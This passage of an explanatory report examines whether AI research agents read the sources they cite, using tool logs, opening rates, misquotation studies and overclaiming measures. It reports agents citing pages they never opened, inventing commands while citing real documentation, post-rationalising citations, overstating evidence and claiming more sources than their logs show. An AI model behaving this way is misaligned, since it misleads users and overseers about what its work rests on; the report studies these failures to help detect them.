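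The fraction in this formula is the same D/T that Simkin and Roychowdhury used to estimate how many authors had consulted the original. DeepSeek's invented titles had no original to consult, and the repeats came from one model answering the same request again. The two researchers' simple formula would still give 1 − 0.226, or about 77% who consulted the original and 23% who copied.

### How much a shared error proves

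Suppose two agents cite the same non-existent paper in separate reports. Either one agent copied the reference from the other's report, both copied it from a third page, or each invented it independently. If we assume for simplicity that copying always reproduces the error, the likelihood ratio in favor of copying is 1 divided by the chance of an independent match. Suppose also that, before seeing the match, an investigator thought copying was fifty times less likely than independent writing.

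| Chance of an independent match | Basis | Likelihood ratio | Odds of copying after the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Simkin and Roychowdhury, for a misprinted page number | 10,000 | 200 to 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Identifier overlap in Topaz and colleagues, as a rough stand-in | 1,000 | 20 to 1 |
| 1 in 20 | Assumed, for models with similar training | 20 | 2 to 5 |

In the last row, independent invention is still the more likely explanation after the match. The true rate probably depends on the kind of error. It may be near the second row for a long invented title with a specific identifier, but could be near the third for a short, conventional name or a famous title with one word wrong.

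A match between two reports that an investigator chose in advance is much stronger evidence of copying than a match found by searching thousands of pairs. If 200 reports on one topic each contain an invented reference, there are 19,900 pairs to compare. If each pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching by coincidence, about 20 pairs would match without any copying.

A shared source can also cause repeated errors, as faulty publisher data did in the Springer Nature case. Xu and colleagues found the same wrong title for a machine-learning paper, "AugMix", in 16 conference papers. Those papers' authors may have got it from OpenReview, a peer-review website, where a button supplies a ready-made reference with the wrong title. In another case, the team traced a faulty reference from one paper to later ones.

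In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 72.6% of respondents took their reference details mainly from Google Scholar's "Cite" button, and only 4.8% copied them from other papers. The survey also asked respondents about their reading, which error counts can't measure directly. Of 75 researchers who used AI tools, 13 admitted to citing an AI-suggested paper without reading its full text.

### Fabricated references in biomedical papers

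Some published papers now cite references that language models invented. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from four collections, including a tenth of recent papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. They searched several databases for each title and measured how much the share they couldn't find had risen since before language models were widely used. Some titles were already missing then because of obscure sources and ordinary mistakes. By August 2025, the share in PubMed Central had risen by 0.27 percentage points, or about one reference in 370.

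This method estimates how many references a model invented but doesn't identify which ones. Its results suggest that journals catch few of them. When Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints (papers released before peer review) to publication, 85.3% of the references they estimated to be fabricated were still in the published versions.

In an earlier audit for *The Lancet*, Topaz's team identified fabricated references one by one. They found 4,046 in 2,810 papers published since January 2023, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026). CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that the share of papers with at least one such reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

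The audit's rate for late 2025 works out at roughly one in 7,700 references, about a twentieth of Zhao and colleagues' estimate. Part of the difference comes from what each team checked. The audit covered only references with a PubMed identifier, which excluded 23% of references, according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026). Invented references may be especially common among the excluded ones. The audit team estimated that 91% of the references it flagged were truly fabricated but, according to Practical Neurology, did not estimate how many fabricated references it had missed.

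Later authors seem to reuse some of these references, but nobody has established how many. Topaz told Columbia Nursing that other papers already cite some of them and that some appear in systematic reviews, but he gave no figure. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication but that other papers already cite. Their main count may miss the most widely copied fabrications, because they treated a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it.

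These entries do not show how the later authors got the reference. They may have found it in Google Scholar itself, as *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) points out, or the same model may have made up the same reference for them.

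## Records of which pages an agent opened

The software that runs an AI agent's tools can record every search the agent makes and every page it opens. These records are more direct evidence of where the agent got a reference than errors in the reference are. A complete record can prove that an agent never opened a page it cited. If the agent did open the page, the record doesn't show how much of the text reached the model.

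### What the records contain

When a developer runs one of OpenAI's models with web search, the response includes an entry for each search, each page opened and each search within a page. The entry for a web search usually includes the query.

The separate list of URLs that the model "consulted" includes every URL retrieved during a search, so a page can be on it without the model having opened it. Some entries are live data feeds for sports, weather or finance rather than pages.

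Anthropic's search tool and page-fetching tool leave different records. For each result, the search tool returns the URL, the title, the date of the page's last update and the content in encrypted form. Developers can't read the encrypted content, but they must send it back to continue the conversation. The only text they can read from the page is a quotation of up to 150 characters attached to each citation.

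A fetch leaves a much better record. An example response from Anthropic includes the page's text in readable form and the time of retrieval, so an investigator can search the text for the passage behind a cited statement even if the page has since changed.

Google's *URL context* describes a tool that reads pages at URLs the developer supplies. The tool's record lists each URL and whether the retrieval succeeded. According to Singha Roy and colleagues, Google's Deep Research agent returns only the finished report and its citation links, so they could not measure how many of the cited pages it had opened.

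### Matching citations to openings

An opening rate is the share of cited pages that the agent opened. Calculating it means comparing two lists of addresses, and the same page can appear on them under different addresses. Singha Roy and colleagues therefore standardised the addresses before comparing them:

1. They removed slashes at the end of an address and tracking parameters, which are codes that websites add to record where a visitor came from.
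2. They treated the abstract page and the PDF of a preprint on arXiv as one document.
3. They counted each cited link once per set of questions, even if several reports cited it.
4. They marked a link as opened if the system had retrieved the page in any form.

The second rule can make a large difference in research reports, which cite many preprints. Suppose an agent opens a paper's abstract page and then cites the PDF. The rule counts the paper as opened, even though the agent may have seen only the abstract. Without the rule, the paper would count as unopened. The rules do not merge a preprint with the version later published in a journal, so if an agent opened one and cited the other, the cited version would count as unopened.

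The team counted successful fetches as page openings for Anthropic's models. For two open research agents, DR Tulu and QUEST, they counted calls to the tool that visits pages.

Page openings were harder to count for OpenAI's models because the text of opened pages came back inside the results of other calls as well as those for opening a page or searching within one. The researchers therefore looked for a header that marks such text. They report that counting only the entries for opening and searching would have missed about three quarters of the openings.

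On a set of questions called ResearcherBench, GPT Luna 5.6 cited 496 pages and opened 95 of them, or 19%. If three quarters of those openings had also been missing from the records, an investigator would have found only about 24 and reported a rate of 5%. Luna would in fact have opened 71 of the 472 pages that seemed unopened.

### How often agents open what they cite

Singha Roy and colleagues tested six systems on 125 research questions in four sets. The last column combines their counts for the four sets.

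| System | ResearcherBench | ScholarQA-CS2 | DeepResearch Bench II | ResearchRubrics | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUEST | 73.8% | 64.9% | 30.5% | 29.4% | 57% |
| GPT Sol 5.6 | 27.7% | 30.0% | 16.1% | 28.2% | 25% |
| GPT Luna 5.6 | 19.2% | 13.3% | 9.3% | 8.9% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.3% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.9% | 2.3% | 1.3% | 0.2% | 1% |
| DR Tulu | 0.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |

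Luna's average of 19% on ResearcherBench combines two kinds of run. In 45 of its 65 reports, Luna opened none of the pages it cited. In the other 20, it opened an average of almost five cited pages per report. For pages it didn't open, it mostly had only short snippets. In 44 of its 65 reports, Sonnet also opened none of the pages it cited.

Sol opened more pages than Luna, although both are OpenAI models with the same search tool, so the rate of opening pages depends partly on the model. It also depends on the settings. OpenAI lets developers choose how much text from search results the model sees, and by default it caps the total web content in a run. It suggests removing the cap for research that requires inspecting many pages.

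These rates may not hold for newer models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI now recommends for research that takes several steps. The rates could be quite different for a model that opens more pages or gets longer extracts from search.

### Text seen without opening the page

The rates for Claude are especially easy to misread because nobody outside Anthropic can see how much of each page its encrypted search results contain. A rate of 2% means that Sonnet rarely fetched the full text of a page it cited, but it may still have read more than a two-line snippet of that page in the search results. Singha Roy and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their figure for Claude as a measure of full-page retrieval only.

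Developers can roughly estimate how much text a search returns from the number of tokens billed. Anthropic charges for search results as input tokens, and its documentation includes an example in which Claude looks up when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born. The example lists 6,039 input tokens for a very short question and a single search. Some of these probably come from the tool's instructions, and the numbers may only be illustrative. If they are realistic, though, the search results contain much more text than the links and titles that the developer can see.

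Claude itself can still see the results later in the conversation, because Anthropic's software decrypts them when the developer sends them back. An investigator could ask Claude to quote what it received from a particular page. The answer might be useful, but it would be Claude's own account, which the investigator could not check against the encrypted original.

The researchers could see that Luna's snippets were short, but they couldn't tell how much Sonnet saw of the pages it didn't fetch. It may have seen a few words of some and most of the text of others. The table therefore doesn't show that Luna reads seven times as many of its sources as Sonnet.

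### Pages opened but not seen in full

The opposite error is to assume the agent read every page it opened. QUEST has by far the highest opening rate, but the model that writes its reports receives only extracts made by another model. Singha Roy and colleagues think this may help explain why QUEST overstated its evidence more than Luna did, despite opening far more pages.

Sometimes a fetch does not return the part of the page that matters. Anthropic's fetch tool does not support pages that load their content with JavaScript, a programming language for web pages. *Key Findings for Claude's Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted*, a report of small-scale tests on software documentation, describes one such page, from which Claude received the title, a notice and a placeholder for a menu, but none of the instructions that a human visitor would see.

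In another test, the tester limited the fetch to 5,000 tokens. The text ended partway through a link in the navigation menu, before the tutorial began. A count of opened pages would probably include both pages, though an agent that cited either could not have learned much from it.

Filtering creates a different problem, because the record can contain text the model never saw. According to Anthropic, when Claude filters search results with a program, it reads only the program's output. An investigator who finds the supporting passage in the fetched page still has to check that the output includes it.

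The record can also lack text that the agent used, or at least searched through. When a program has already processed the search results, Anthropic lets developers who don't need the raw results remove both the searches and their results from the response. A developer who turns on this setting to keep responses short may later be unable to show where a statement came from.

When the record includes the text that reached the model, that text is better evidence than the fact that the agent opened the page. Suppose a report cites a 40-page study for a figure on page 30, and the record shows that the tool cut the text off at page 20. The citation is correct and the agent opened the study, but the model must have got the figure from somewhere else, such as a snippet, another source or its memory. If the text that reached the model does include the figure, the model could have taken it from there,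 or it may already have known it.

### Search records from real conversations

Singha Roy and colleagues gave agents research questions chosen for testing. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, instead studied everyday chatbot use. They recruited 613 people who requested their chat histories from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or DeepSeek under European data-protection law, which entitles users to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. The participants donated 171,264 conversations to the study.

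They used these files to recover the web searches, the addresses each search returned and the links in the final answers. They did not count page openings, so their results show only which of the returned pages the final answers linked to.

| Platform | Search results per answer | Links cited per answer | Share of results cited | Cited links not among the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 28.4 | 4.0 | 13.3% | 5.3% |
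| Claude | 16.6 | 3.5 | 19.9% | 4.6% |
| Grok | 40.7 | 0.7 | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek | 14.4 | 4.9 | 34.1% | 0% |

A platform can cite a small share of its search results simply because its searches return so many. ChatGPT cited more links per answer than Claude, but a smaller share of its search results. The product around the model also seems to affect this share. When the researchers sent 1,000 prompts to Grok 4.3 through its developer interface, it cited 25.5% of its results, compared with 1.8% for Grok in the donated conversations.

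The last column, which covers cited addresses that were not among the search results, is the most relevant to whether an agent read its sources. Amani and colleagues attribute these links to the model's memory but acknowledge that this is an approximation. A user might have pasted the link into the conversation, or the model might have found it on a page it opened. The zero for DeepSeek is uninformative because its files can only record citations to search results.

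Some later ChatGPT models cited these links less often. They made up 7.3% of the links cited by GPT-4o, 1.5% for GPT-5 and 0.1% for GPT-5.2. But the share was 8.4% for the smaller GPT-5 mini.

The study also found a problem with Rao and colleagues' test for made-up addresses. Amani and colleagues ran a similar check against the Wayback Machine. It classed 3,277 of ChatGPT's links as made up, but the search tool had returned 3,190 of them. Most of these pages probably existed and then disappeared without being archived; it seems much less likely that the search tool invented their addresses. Without the search records, an investigator would have blamed the model for all 3,277.

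The researchers then asked where the content of the answers came from. They split each answer into claims and downloaded the text of the pages. A judge model first checked the citations attached to each claim, then the other citations in the answer, and finally the search results that the answer didn't cite.

The attached citations supported 30% to 46% of claims, depending on the platform and on whether the answer came from a real conversation or the developer interface. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14% to 53% of claims were supported only by search results that the answer did not cite. For at least 15–20% of claims, the judge found no support in any of the pages.

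Amani and colleagues take the middle group as a sign that chatbots use sources without crediting them. That may often be true, but the test shows only that an uncited page supports the claim. When a search returns 40 pages on a topic, at least one will probably support almost any well-known fact about it, including facts the model could have stated without searching. The downloaded pages may also contain passages the chatbot never received.

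The claims without support are also ambiguous. Many probably came from the model's memory, but others may have come from pages that changed before they were downloaded, or may have had support that the judge model missed. The researchers tested the judge on 30 examples, and it agreed with the majority of three human annotators in 93% of them. But the annotators agreed with one another in only 78% of comparisons, so their verdicts are a somewhat unreliable standard.

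### Letting agents cite only pages they visited

One way to raise the opening rate is to forbid an agent to cite anything it hasn't opened. In *Dr.Credit*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a research agent to follow such a rule. The agent has separate tools for searching and visiting pages. Each search result gets an identifier starting with S, and each page the agent successfully visits gets one starting with W. The agent's instructions require it to cite only W identifiers and to mark the exact words each source supports.

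The agent can visit only pages that an earlier search returned. If a visit fails, the tool reports an error and the page gets no W identifier, so a valid citation can't point to a page that never loaded. Software can check the whole rule by comparing the identifiers in the report with those in the record, which also avoids having to match different versions of an address.

The agent learned the rule partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts and training favours those that earn a higher reward. Citations determined 15% of the reward for a finished report:

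citation reward = 0.4 × share of references that match evidence from the run + 0.6 × support score

The first part, which checks the identifiers, therefore makes up 6% of the total reward. The support score is the harmonic mean of two numbers: how well all the cited pages together support a claim, and what fraction of them support it individually. If two pages together fully support a claim but only one does so alone, the score is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.67. So the agent loses reward if it adds a page that contributes nothing.

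DR Tulu, by contrast, opened only 5 of the 2,120 links it cited in tests by Singha Roy and colleagues, even though both agents are based on Qwen3-8B. A low opening rate therefore doesn't show that a model is unable to open its sources. Its training, or the rules its designers chose, may not have required it to.

A report can follow the rule even if the agent saw only part of each source it cites. As in QUEST, a second model reads the page and returns an extract, here limited to 2,048 tokens. That may cover most of an average web page, but it is less than 2% of a 125,000-token research paper. If the second model leaves out an important qualification, the agent can't tell, even though the system did open the cited page.

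The rule also doesn't establish that a page influenced the statement that cites it. An agent can still post-rationalise by deciding what to say first, then opening a page just so it can cite it.

The rule also doesn't account for facts the agent learns from snippets, which it sees before deciding which pages to visit and which stay in its context. During training, Zhu and colleagues even gave the agent a little credit when a snippet from a page it never visited helped with the task. But if the agent uses a fact from such a snippet, the rule prevents it from citing that page, so it must leave the fact uncited, cite a different page or make another visit.

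### When an agent says it has read a source

Agents sometimes describe their own research, for instance by telling the user that they reviewed twenty studies. Readers may find this more reassuring than a list of links, but the claim needs to be checked separately. If the record is complete and shows three page visits, the agent did not read twenty full studies. It may have seen snippets or abstracts from all twenty, and whether that counts as reviewing them depends on what the user understands by "reviewed".

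*ChatGPT-interpreted vs Raw* outlines a simple test of a model's claims about how many sources it consulted. One script asks an older OpenAI search model for that number, and another counts the sources in the software's record. If the model reports 12 sources and the record contains one, the tester counts the discrepancy as a finding.

The two scripts use different OpenAI interfaces, so the model's account and the record come from separate runs. A model might accurately report 12 sources in one run and use only one in the other. According to OpenAI, the interface used for the model's account doesn't provide complete source lists, so that account can't be checked against its own run.

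A sounder test would compare the agent's claims with the record from the same run. The investigator would ask the agent which pages it had opened in full, then calculate what share of them the record shows as unopened, failed or cut short. It would help to ask also about pages the agent saw only as snippets, because otherwise an agent that claimed to have read nothing would get a perfect score.

Models can describe the limits of what they saw, at least when asked directly. In the tests reported in *Key Findings for Claude's Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted*, Claude correctly identified that the instructions were missing from the JavaScript page and confirmed that the shortened page had ended before the tutorial. The tests do not show that Claude would have mentioned either fact without being asked, or that it would have avoided citing the pages in a report.

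Failed retrievals are a likely source of false statements, and investigators can easily miss them. When a search fails, Anthropic's software still marks the developer's request as successful and puts the error message inside the response, so a script that checks only the request's status would count the search as successful. Google's tool gives a separate status for each URL, which makes this mistake easier to avoid.

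Even a complete record usually comes from the company that runs the agent's tools, and outsiders have to trust that it is accurate. Anthropic's software rejects its encrypted search results if anyone has altered them. But only Anthropic can decrypt the results, so this mainly protects Anthropic from changes by developers and does not let a reader verify what the agent saw.

A digitally signed record could provide stronger evidence. If a website or an independent service signed the text it sent, together with the time, anyone with the right public key could confirm that neither had changed. But the signature would cover only the text sent to the agent's tools, which could still shorten it before the model saw it.

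The website's server log is another possible check, since it records requests for each page. But an agent can use a page without sending a request that the log would record. For example, OpenAI lets developers restrict its search tool to stored copies, in which case the tool doesn't contact the website during the run. A logged request isn't conclusive either, because a computer may have downloaded the page without all of the text reaching the model.

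## Misquotation, drift and misattribution

An investigator who has no record of an agent's searches can still compare its report with the sources it cites. The report might leave out a condition that a study states only on page 12, or credit the study with a figure that appears nowhere in it. Such errors are weaker evidence than they seem that the agent never saw the full text, because writers also distort sources they have read. The same caution applies to scholars who misquote papers, though people often conclude that they haven't read them. Writers can also describe a source accurately without having read it.

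### Misquotation in medical papers

Researchers who check references distinguish citation errors, such as the misprints that Simkin and Roychowdhury counted, from quotation errors, in which the source does not support the statement that cites it. Quotation errors can occur in paraphrases as well as direct quotes.

Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that had checked 32,074 quotations. They estimated that 16.9% of quotations were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 14.1% to 20.0%. They also estimated rates for three kinds of error:

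- Major errors (8.0%): the source does not support the statement at all. One example is the claim that immediate memory span is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, with references to sources that never mention the syndrome.
- Minor errors (7.8%): the statement contains a slip too small to contradict the main point. One paper mentioned 42 patients where the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.
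- Secondary quotations (5.3%): the statement cites a source, such as a review, that took the claim from somewhere else.

Fewer studies reported each kind separately, so the three rates do not add up to the total. Results also vary so much between studies that a new one could plausibly find a total anywhere from 5% to 46%. Baethge and Jergas found no improvement since the 1980s.

An earlier review by the same two researchers, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (2015), put the total error rate at 25.4%. Most of the difference comes from the denominator. Many studies counted errors per reference, but medical authors cite each reference an average of 1.56 times per paper. If 100 references lead to 156 quotations and 25 of those are wrong, the rate is 25% per reference but 16% per quotation. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated the older studies per quotation, they got 17.0%.

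People who check quotations agree fairly well overall, with an average kappa of 0.73 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). But in one study that the 2015 review describes, kappa for minor errors was only 0.26. A missing qualification is often a minor error, so it is the kind of distortion checkers are most likely to disagree about.

Of the three kinds, only secondary quotation gives evidence of how an author found a claim, and it mostly identifies authors who were open about it. An author who reads a review and cites it has made a secondary quotation. If the author cites the original study instead, the citation hides the use of the review, and a checker will find nothing wrong if the review was accurate.

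*How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts errors more finely, into nine categories. Three seem relevant to partial reading. "Over-generalisation" means that the citing sentence extends a specific finding to a broader claim, for example from Twitter to all social media. "Partial evidence" means that the source supports only part of the sentence, and "no evidence" means that it supports none of it. An author who saw only an abstract might over-generalise. Merging two sources might leave a claim partly supported, and adding a reference from memory might leave it unsupported. But the categories describe mismatches between the citing sentence and the source, and each mismatch has several possible causes.

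### Misquoting a paper one has read

Some of these causes involve authors who know the source well. Small Pond Science's *How often are you cited correctly?*, a blog post by an ant researcher, lists several from experience. People remember a finding correctly but cite the wrong paper from the same laboratory, write down something they believe and then look for a reference (the human version of post-rationalisation), or trust an abstract that overstates the paper's findings. Baethge and Jergas add that authors sometimes revise a manuscript without updating its references.

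Papers can also become the standard reference for a claim they don't contain. The blogger once needed a source for a general statement about how nutrients vary across tropical soils, and a colleague suggested a paper by Fittkau and Klinge. The blogger doubted that the paper contained the statement, but the colleague replied that it was the one people cite for such things. An outsider who found the resulting misquotation might assume that nobody involved knew the paper, even though the blogger knew it well enough to object.

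A correct quotation is weak evidence that an author read the paper. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the authors who cite a paper have read it, and that 10% of readers and 30% of non-readers misquote it. A misquotation then raises the probability that an author didn't read the paper from 50% to 75%, but an accurate quotation lowers it only to 44%, because 70% of non-readers also quote the paper accurately.

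### The 1980 letter on opioid addiction

*The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens, 2025) uses a 1980 letter by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick in the *New England Journal of Medicine* as its main example of misquotation. The letter reported that addiction was rare in a sample of hospital patients who received opioids. By 2017, more than 600 publications had cited it, but fewer than 20% of them mentioned that the patients were in hospital. Many treated the letter as evidence that doctors could safely prescribe opioids in general, and this belief contributed to the later epidemic of opioid addiction.

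The letter's title, "Addiction rare in patients treated with narcotics", doesn't mention the hospital setting. An author who had seen only the title, or who took the claim from another paper that left out the setting, would naturally leave it out too. But the letter fits on a single page, so many of the authors who dropped the setting may have read the whole letter and either thought the detail unimportant or preferred the stronger claim.

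The omission therefore doesn't rule out any route. A citation that mentions the hospital setting is more informative, because its author can't have learned about the setting from the title. But the author may have found it in another paper that described the letter accurately.

### Fidelity across 13 million citations

Chen and colleagues wanted to measure such changes on a much larger scale. Their method had four steps:

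1. From papers with full text available, they selected sentences that end with a single reference in brackets. A classifier kept the sentences that cite earlier work as background.
2. A second classifier went through each cited paper and kept the sentences that state results or conclusions, about 30% of the text.
3. A model trained on human judgements compared the citing sentence with each of these. It gave a score from 1, for completely different claims, to 5, for identical ones.
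4. The highest of these scores became the citation's fidelity.

This produced about 13 million sentence pairs, most scoring around 3.5. In one high-scoring pair (4.1), both sentences say that exposure to music and speech before birth may reduce autistic traits. In a low-scoring pair (2.8), the citing sentence says that brain scans of the same person vary with diet and time of day, while the closest match in the source is about differences between scanners.

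The second score doesn't show that the citation was wrong, because the source may discuss diet and time of day in a sentence that the classifier removed. Chen and colleagues say that low fidelity differs from miscitation, since an author may also generalise a claim or combine it with other work.

Fidelity was higher when the cited paper was recent, in the same field or freely available. It was also higher when authors cited their own work, when the team was medium-sized, and when the first author had a lower h-index, a measure of how many widely cited papers a researcher has written. Chen and colleagues interpret most of these patterns as signs of closer engagement with the source. The self-citation result fits that interpretation, since authors have presumably read their own papers, but they also reuse their own phrasing, which would raise the score whether or not they had looked at the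 paper again.

They then tested whether claims degrade as they pass from paper to paper, using a quasi-experiment, which compares groups that the researchers did not assign. In this design, an intermediate paper, B, cites an original paper, A. Some later papers, C, cite both A and B, while others, D, cite A but not B. The researchers found about 50,000 pairs of C and D papers that reported the same claim from A and matched in field and year of publication.

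On average, fidelity to A was 0.06 points lower for the papers that also cited B. It also tended to be lower when B was less faithful to A. Chen and colleagues call this a "telephone effect", after the children's game in which a whispered message changes as it passes along.

The second finding is a correlation with more than one explanation. If A's claim is hard to put in one sentence, both B and C may distort it without either copying the other. Citing B is also only a rough sign of having read it. D may rely on an intermediate paper that it doesn't cite, which would make the measured difference too small. But C may score lower only because it combines the findings of A and B in one sentence.

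Even if second-hand reading caused the whole difference, the difference would be little help in judging a single citation, though an effect this small can matter across millions of them. If we assume that scores in both groups follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, a citation a full point below average would be only about 1.3 times as likely to come from a paper that cited an intermediary.

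### Finding the agent that made the error

Scholars leave no record of how a claim passed from one paper to the next, but the developer of an agent system with several models can record every message between them. Hirsch and colleagues used such records from three open research systems (Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit) to find where errors began.

For each sentence, a judge model, GPT-5-mini, looked for supporting passages in the text that the agent had received, not in the original web pages. It then checked whether those passages had citations and whether the agent had carried the citations over. The test can find four types of error:

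- Hallucination: the inputs do not fully support the sentence.
- Uncited input reliance: the inputs support the sentence, but only with the help of passages that have no citation.
- Uncited output: passages with citations support the sentence, but the agent attached no citation to it.
- Insufficient citations: the sentence has citations, but they leave out a source that it needed.

Hallucination is the only one of the four cases in which the content itself is wrong. In the other three, the agent had text that supported its statement but lost track of where the text came from.

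The team ran the systems on 20 research questions and sampled up to 10 sentences per agent for each. These are the shares with an error:

| Role | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, extracts from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | not tested |
| Searcher, summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher, who writes notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter, who drafts chapters | none | 61.6% | none |
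| Orchestrator, who finishes the report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Agents that worked on one page at a time made the fewest errors, while AI-Q's summaries merged several pages. The choice of model probably matters too. TrajectoryKit uses a small open model for every role, but the other two use much stronger models for their orchestrators than for their searchers or researchers. Human annotators repeated the judge's task on 50 sentences from AI-Q, and their final verdicts matched the judge's in 76% of cases.

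Hirsch and colleagues also traced errors backwards from the finished reports. For each sentence that its citations did not support, they first checked whether the orchestrator had faithfully passed on what it received. If it had, they checked the agent that had supplied the text, and so on until they found an error. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors arose at the orchestrator and almost all the rest at the researcher. The orchestrator accounted for 52.6% of the errors in MS-Agent and 100% in TrajectoryKit.

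This procedure tends to attribute errors to the orchestrator because it stops at the first error it finds. If a researcher makes up a claim and the orchestrator then drops the claim's citation, the procedure attributes the error to the orchestrator. As the table shows, the 84.7% therefore doesn't mean that the earlier agents were reliable.

About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes. In most cases, the system had received text that supported the statement. Someone who compared the reports with the cited pages might still conclude that it had invented all the unsupported statements, because the cited pages don't support the statements in either kind of error.

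In one error that the team traced, AI-Q reported that infrastructure makes up roughly 6–7% of the assets of large pension investors and cited an OECD survey that does not support the figures. The researcher agent had taken the figures from other documents but cited only the survey, and the orchestrator copied both the figures and the citation. A reader might instead suspect that the system had misread the survey or never opened it.

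In another case, false content looked more plausible after a second agent, the orchestrator, shortened it. The question was about Google Kubernetes Engine, a service that runs software on groups of computers. The researcher agent invented a procedure, with commands, for adding and removing computers on a schedule, and cited Google's real documentation, which contains no such commands. The orchestrator reduced this to a general remark that the service could set scheduled limits through "managed capabilities", and kept the citation. The final report therefore omitted the invented commands, which would have been easy to check.

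Hirsch and colleagues also found a statement that was partly accurate even though the system had not received the relevant text. AI-Q's orchestrator described a study of what Japanese consumers would pay for food safety. Nothing in its inputs supported two parts of its sentence, but the cited page discusses some of those points. The researchers suggest that the model already had information about these issues. A check against the cited page would have marked the matching points as supported, although they probably came from the model's memory.

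The team then gave AI-Q's orchestrator the original extracts from web pages instead of the researcher's notes. The share of claims supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, and the share of relevant citations rose from 87.6% to 94.1%. The orchestrator still had only extracts, so it cited more accurately without reading the full pages.

### Measuring overclaiming

A dropped qualification may seem a better sign of snippet reading than a wrong citation, because qualifications tend to appear in the body of a document. Singha Roy and colleagues measured how often agents drop them, calling a claim "smoothed" if it draws a conclusion from several pieces of evidence and has some support, but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole allows.

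Their measure, SmoothScore, works as follows:

1. A model extracts the main conclusions from a report, usually four to eight of them, along with any hedges.
2. It goes through the full text of each cited document twice, once for evidence that supports the conclusion and once for evidence that contradicts or limits it.
3. It groups the evidence by topic, so that findings on the same point appear together.
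4. A stronger model, GPT-5, scores the conclusion by the smallest change that would make it faithful to this evidence.

A score of 1 means the claim needs no change, and 2 means it needs a caveat. A score of 3 means an important part needs revision, 4 means the conclusion needs to be substantially narrowed or rebalanced, and 5 means the conclusion needs to be replaced.

For example, one report on AI systems that must learn new tasks without forgetting old ones concluded that they should protect important parameters only softly and never freeze them permanently. The claim scored 4 because some of the cited documents had evidence that freezing works. When the model that wrote the report was given the full documents and told to stay within the evidence, it presented freezing and softer protection as alternatives, and the claim scored 1.

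Two of the researchers scored 73 claims by hand to check the judge, GPT-5. It gave the same score as the first researcher in 56% of cases and was within one point in 93%. The two researchers agreed with each other only slightly more often, at 58% and 96%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, when used as the judge, matched the first researcher in only 19% of cases and tended to give higher scores. A SmoothScore is therefore useful mainly for comparing reports scored by the same judge.

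### Giving the agent the full documents

If agents overclaim because they see only snippets, giving them the full text should largely solve the problem. To test this, Singha Roy and colleagues had GPT Luna 5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 rewrite their reports on 61 questions from the full documents, with web search turned off. In two of the four conditions, the researchers also told the model to state the setting of each result, point out disagreements and avoid combining findings into a stronger conclusion.

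| Condition | Luna, mean score | Sonnet 5, mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 1.95 (1.84–2.07) | 2.54 (2.44–2.63) |
| Web search with instructions | 1.88 (1.78–1.98) | 2.23 (2.12–2.34) |
| Full documents | 1.80 (1.70–1.91) | 2.38 (2.27–2.49) |
| Full documents with instructions | 1.52 (1.44–1.60) | 1.78 (1.67–1.88) |

The numbers in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. The documents alone made a small difference, and for both models the interval overlaps with the one for web search. Combining the documents with the instructions produced a larger improvement than the sum of their separate effects. For Luna, the separate effects were 0.07 and 0.15, but the mean fell by 0.43 with both. The instructions probably helped more with the documents present because the model then had access to the limitations and a reason to mention them.

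Sonnet's result is harder to interpret because nobody outside Anthropic knows how much text its search results contained. If they included long passages from each page, the full documents may have added little. Luna's snippets were short, so its small improvement is better evidence that overclaiming continues when the full text is available.

In these results, overclaiming is only weak evidence of which route a model used. Without instructions, 29.4% of Luna's claims scored 3 or more when it used web search, compared with 23.4% when it had the full documents, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. If an investigator initially thought the two routes equally likely, finding one such claim would raise the probability of web search from 50% to 56%. For Sonnet, the ratio is about 1.2.

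When the agent is told to be careful, the ratios rise to about 2.1 for Luna and 1.8 for Sonnet. Overclaiming is a better clue in that case because an agent with the full text has less reason to leave out a limitation. Several overclaims in one report would be stronger evidence than one, but an investigator couldn't just multiply the ratios. Claims in the same report share a topic and a writing style, so their errors tend to occur together.

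Differences between models are also larger than the effect of supplying the documents. Luna averaged 1.95 with web search, which was better than Sonnet's 2.38 with the full documents. Anyone who used overclaiming as a sign of snippet reading would probably have guessed that Luna had the full documents and Sonnet did not. The same problem arises with QUEST, which opened far more of its cited pages than Luna but scored worse, with means of 2.50 to 2.88 on the four question sets, compared with 1.66 to 1.95 for Luna.

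### Overclaiming with the text in view

Some kinds of overclaiming have little to do with how much of each source the agent saw. Singha Roy and colleagues describe three common patterns, including scope expansion, in which the agent presents a result from one setting as general. Reading the full document could help here, because the document usually describes the setting.

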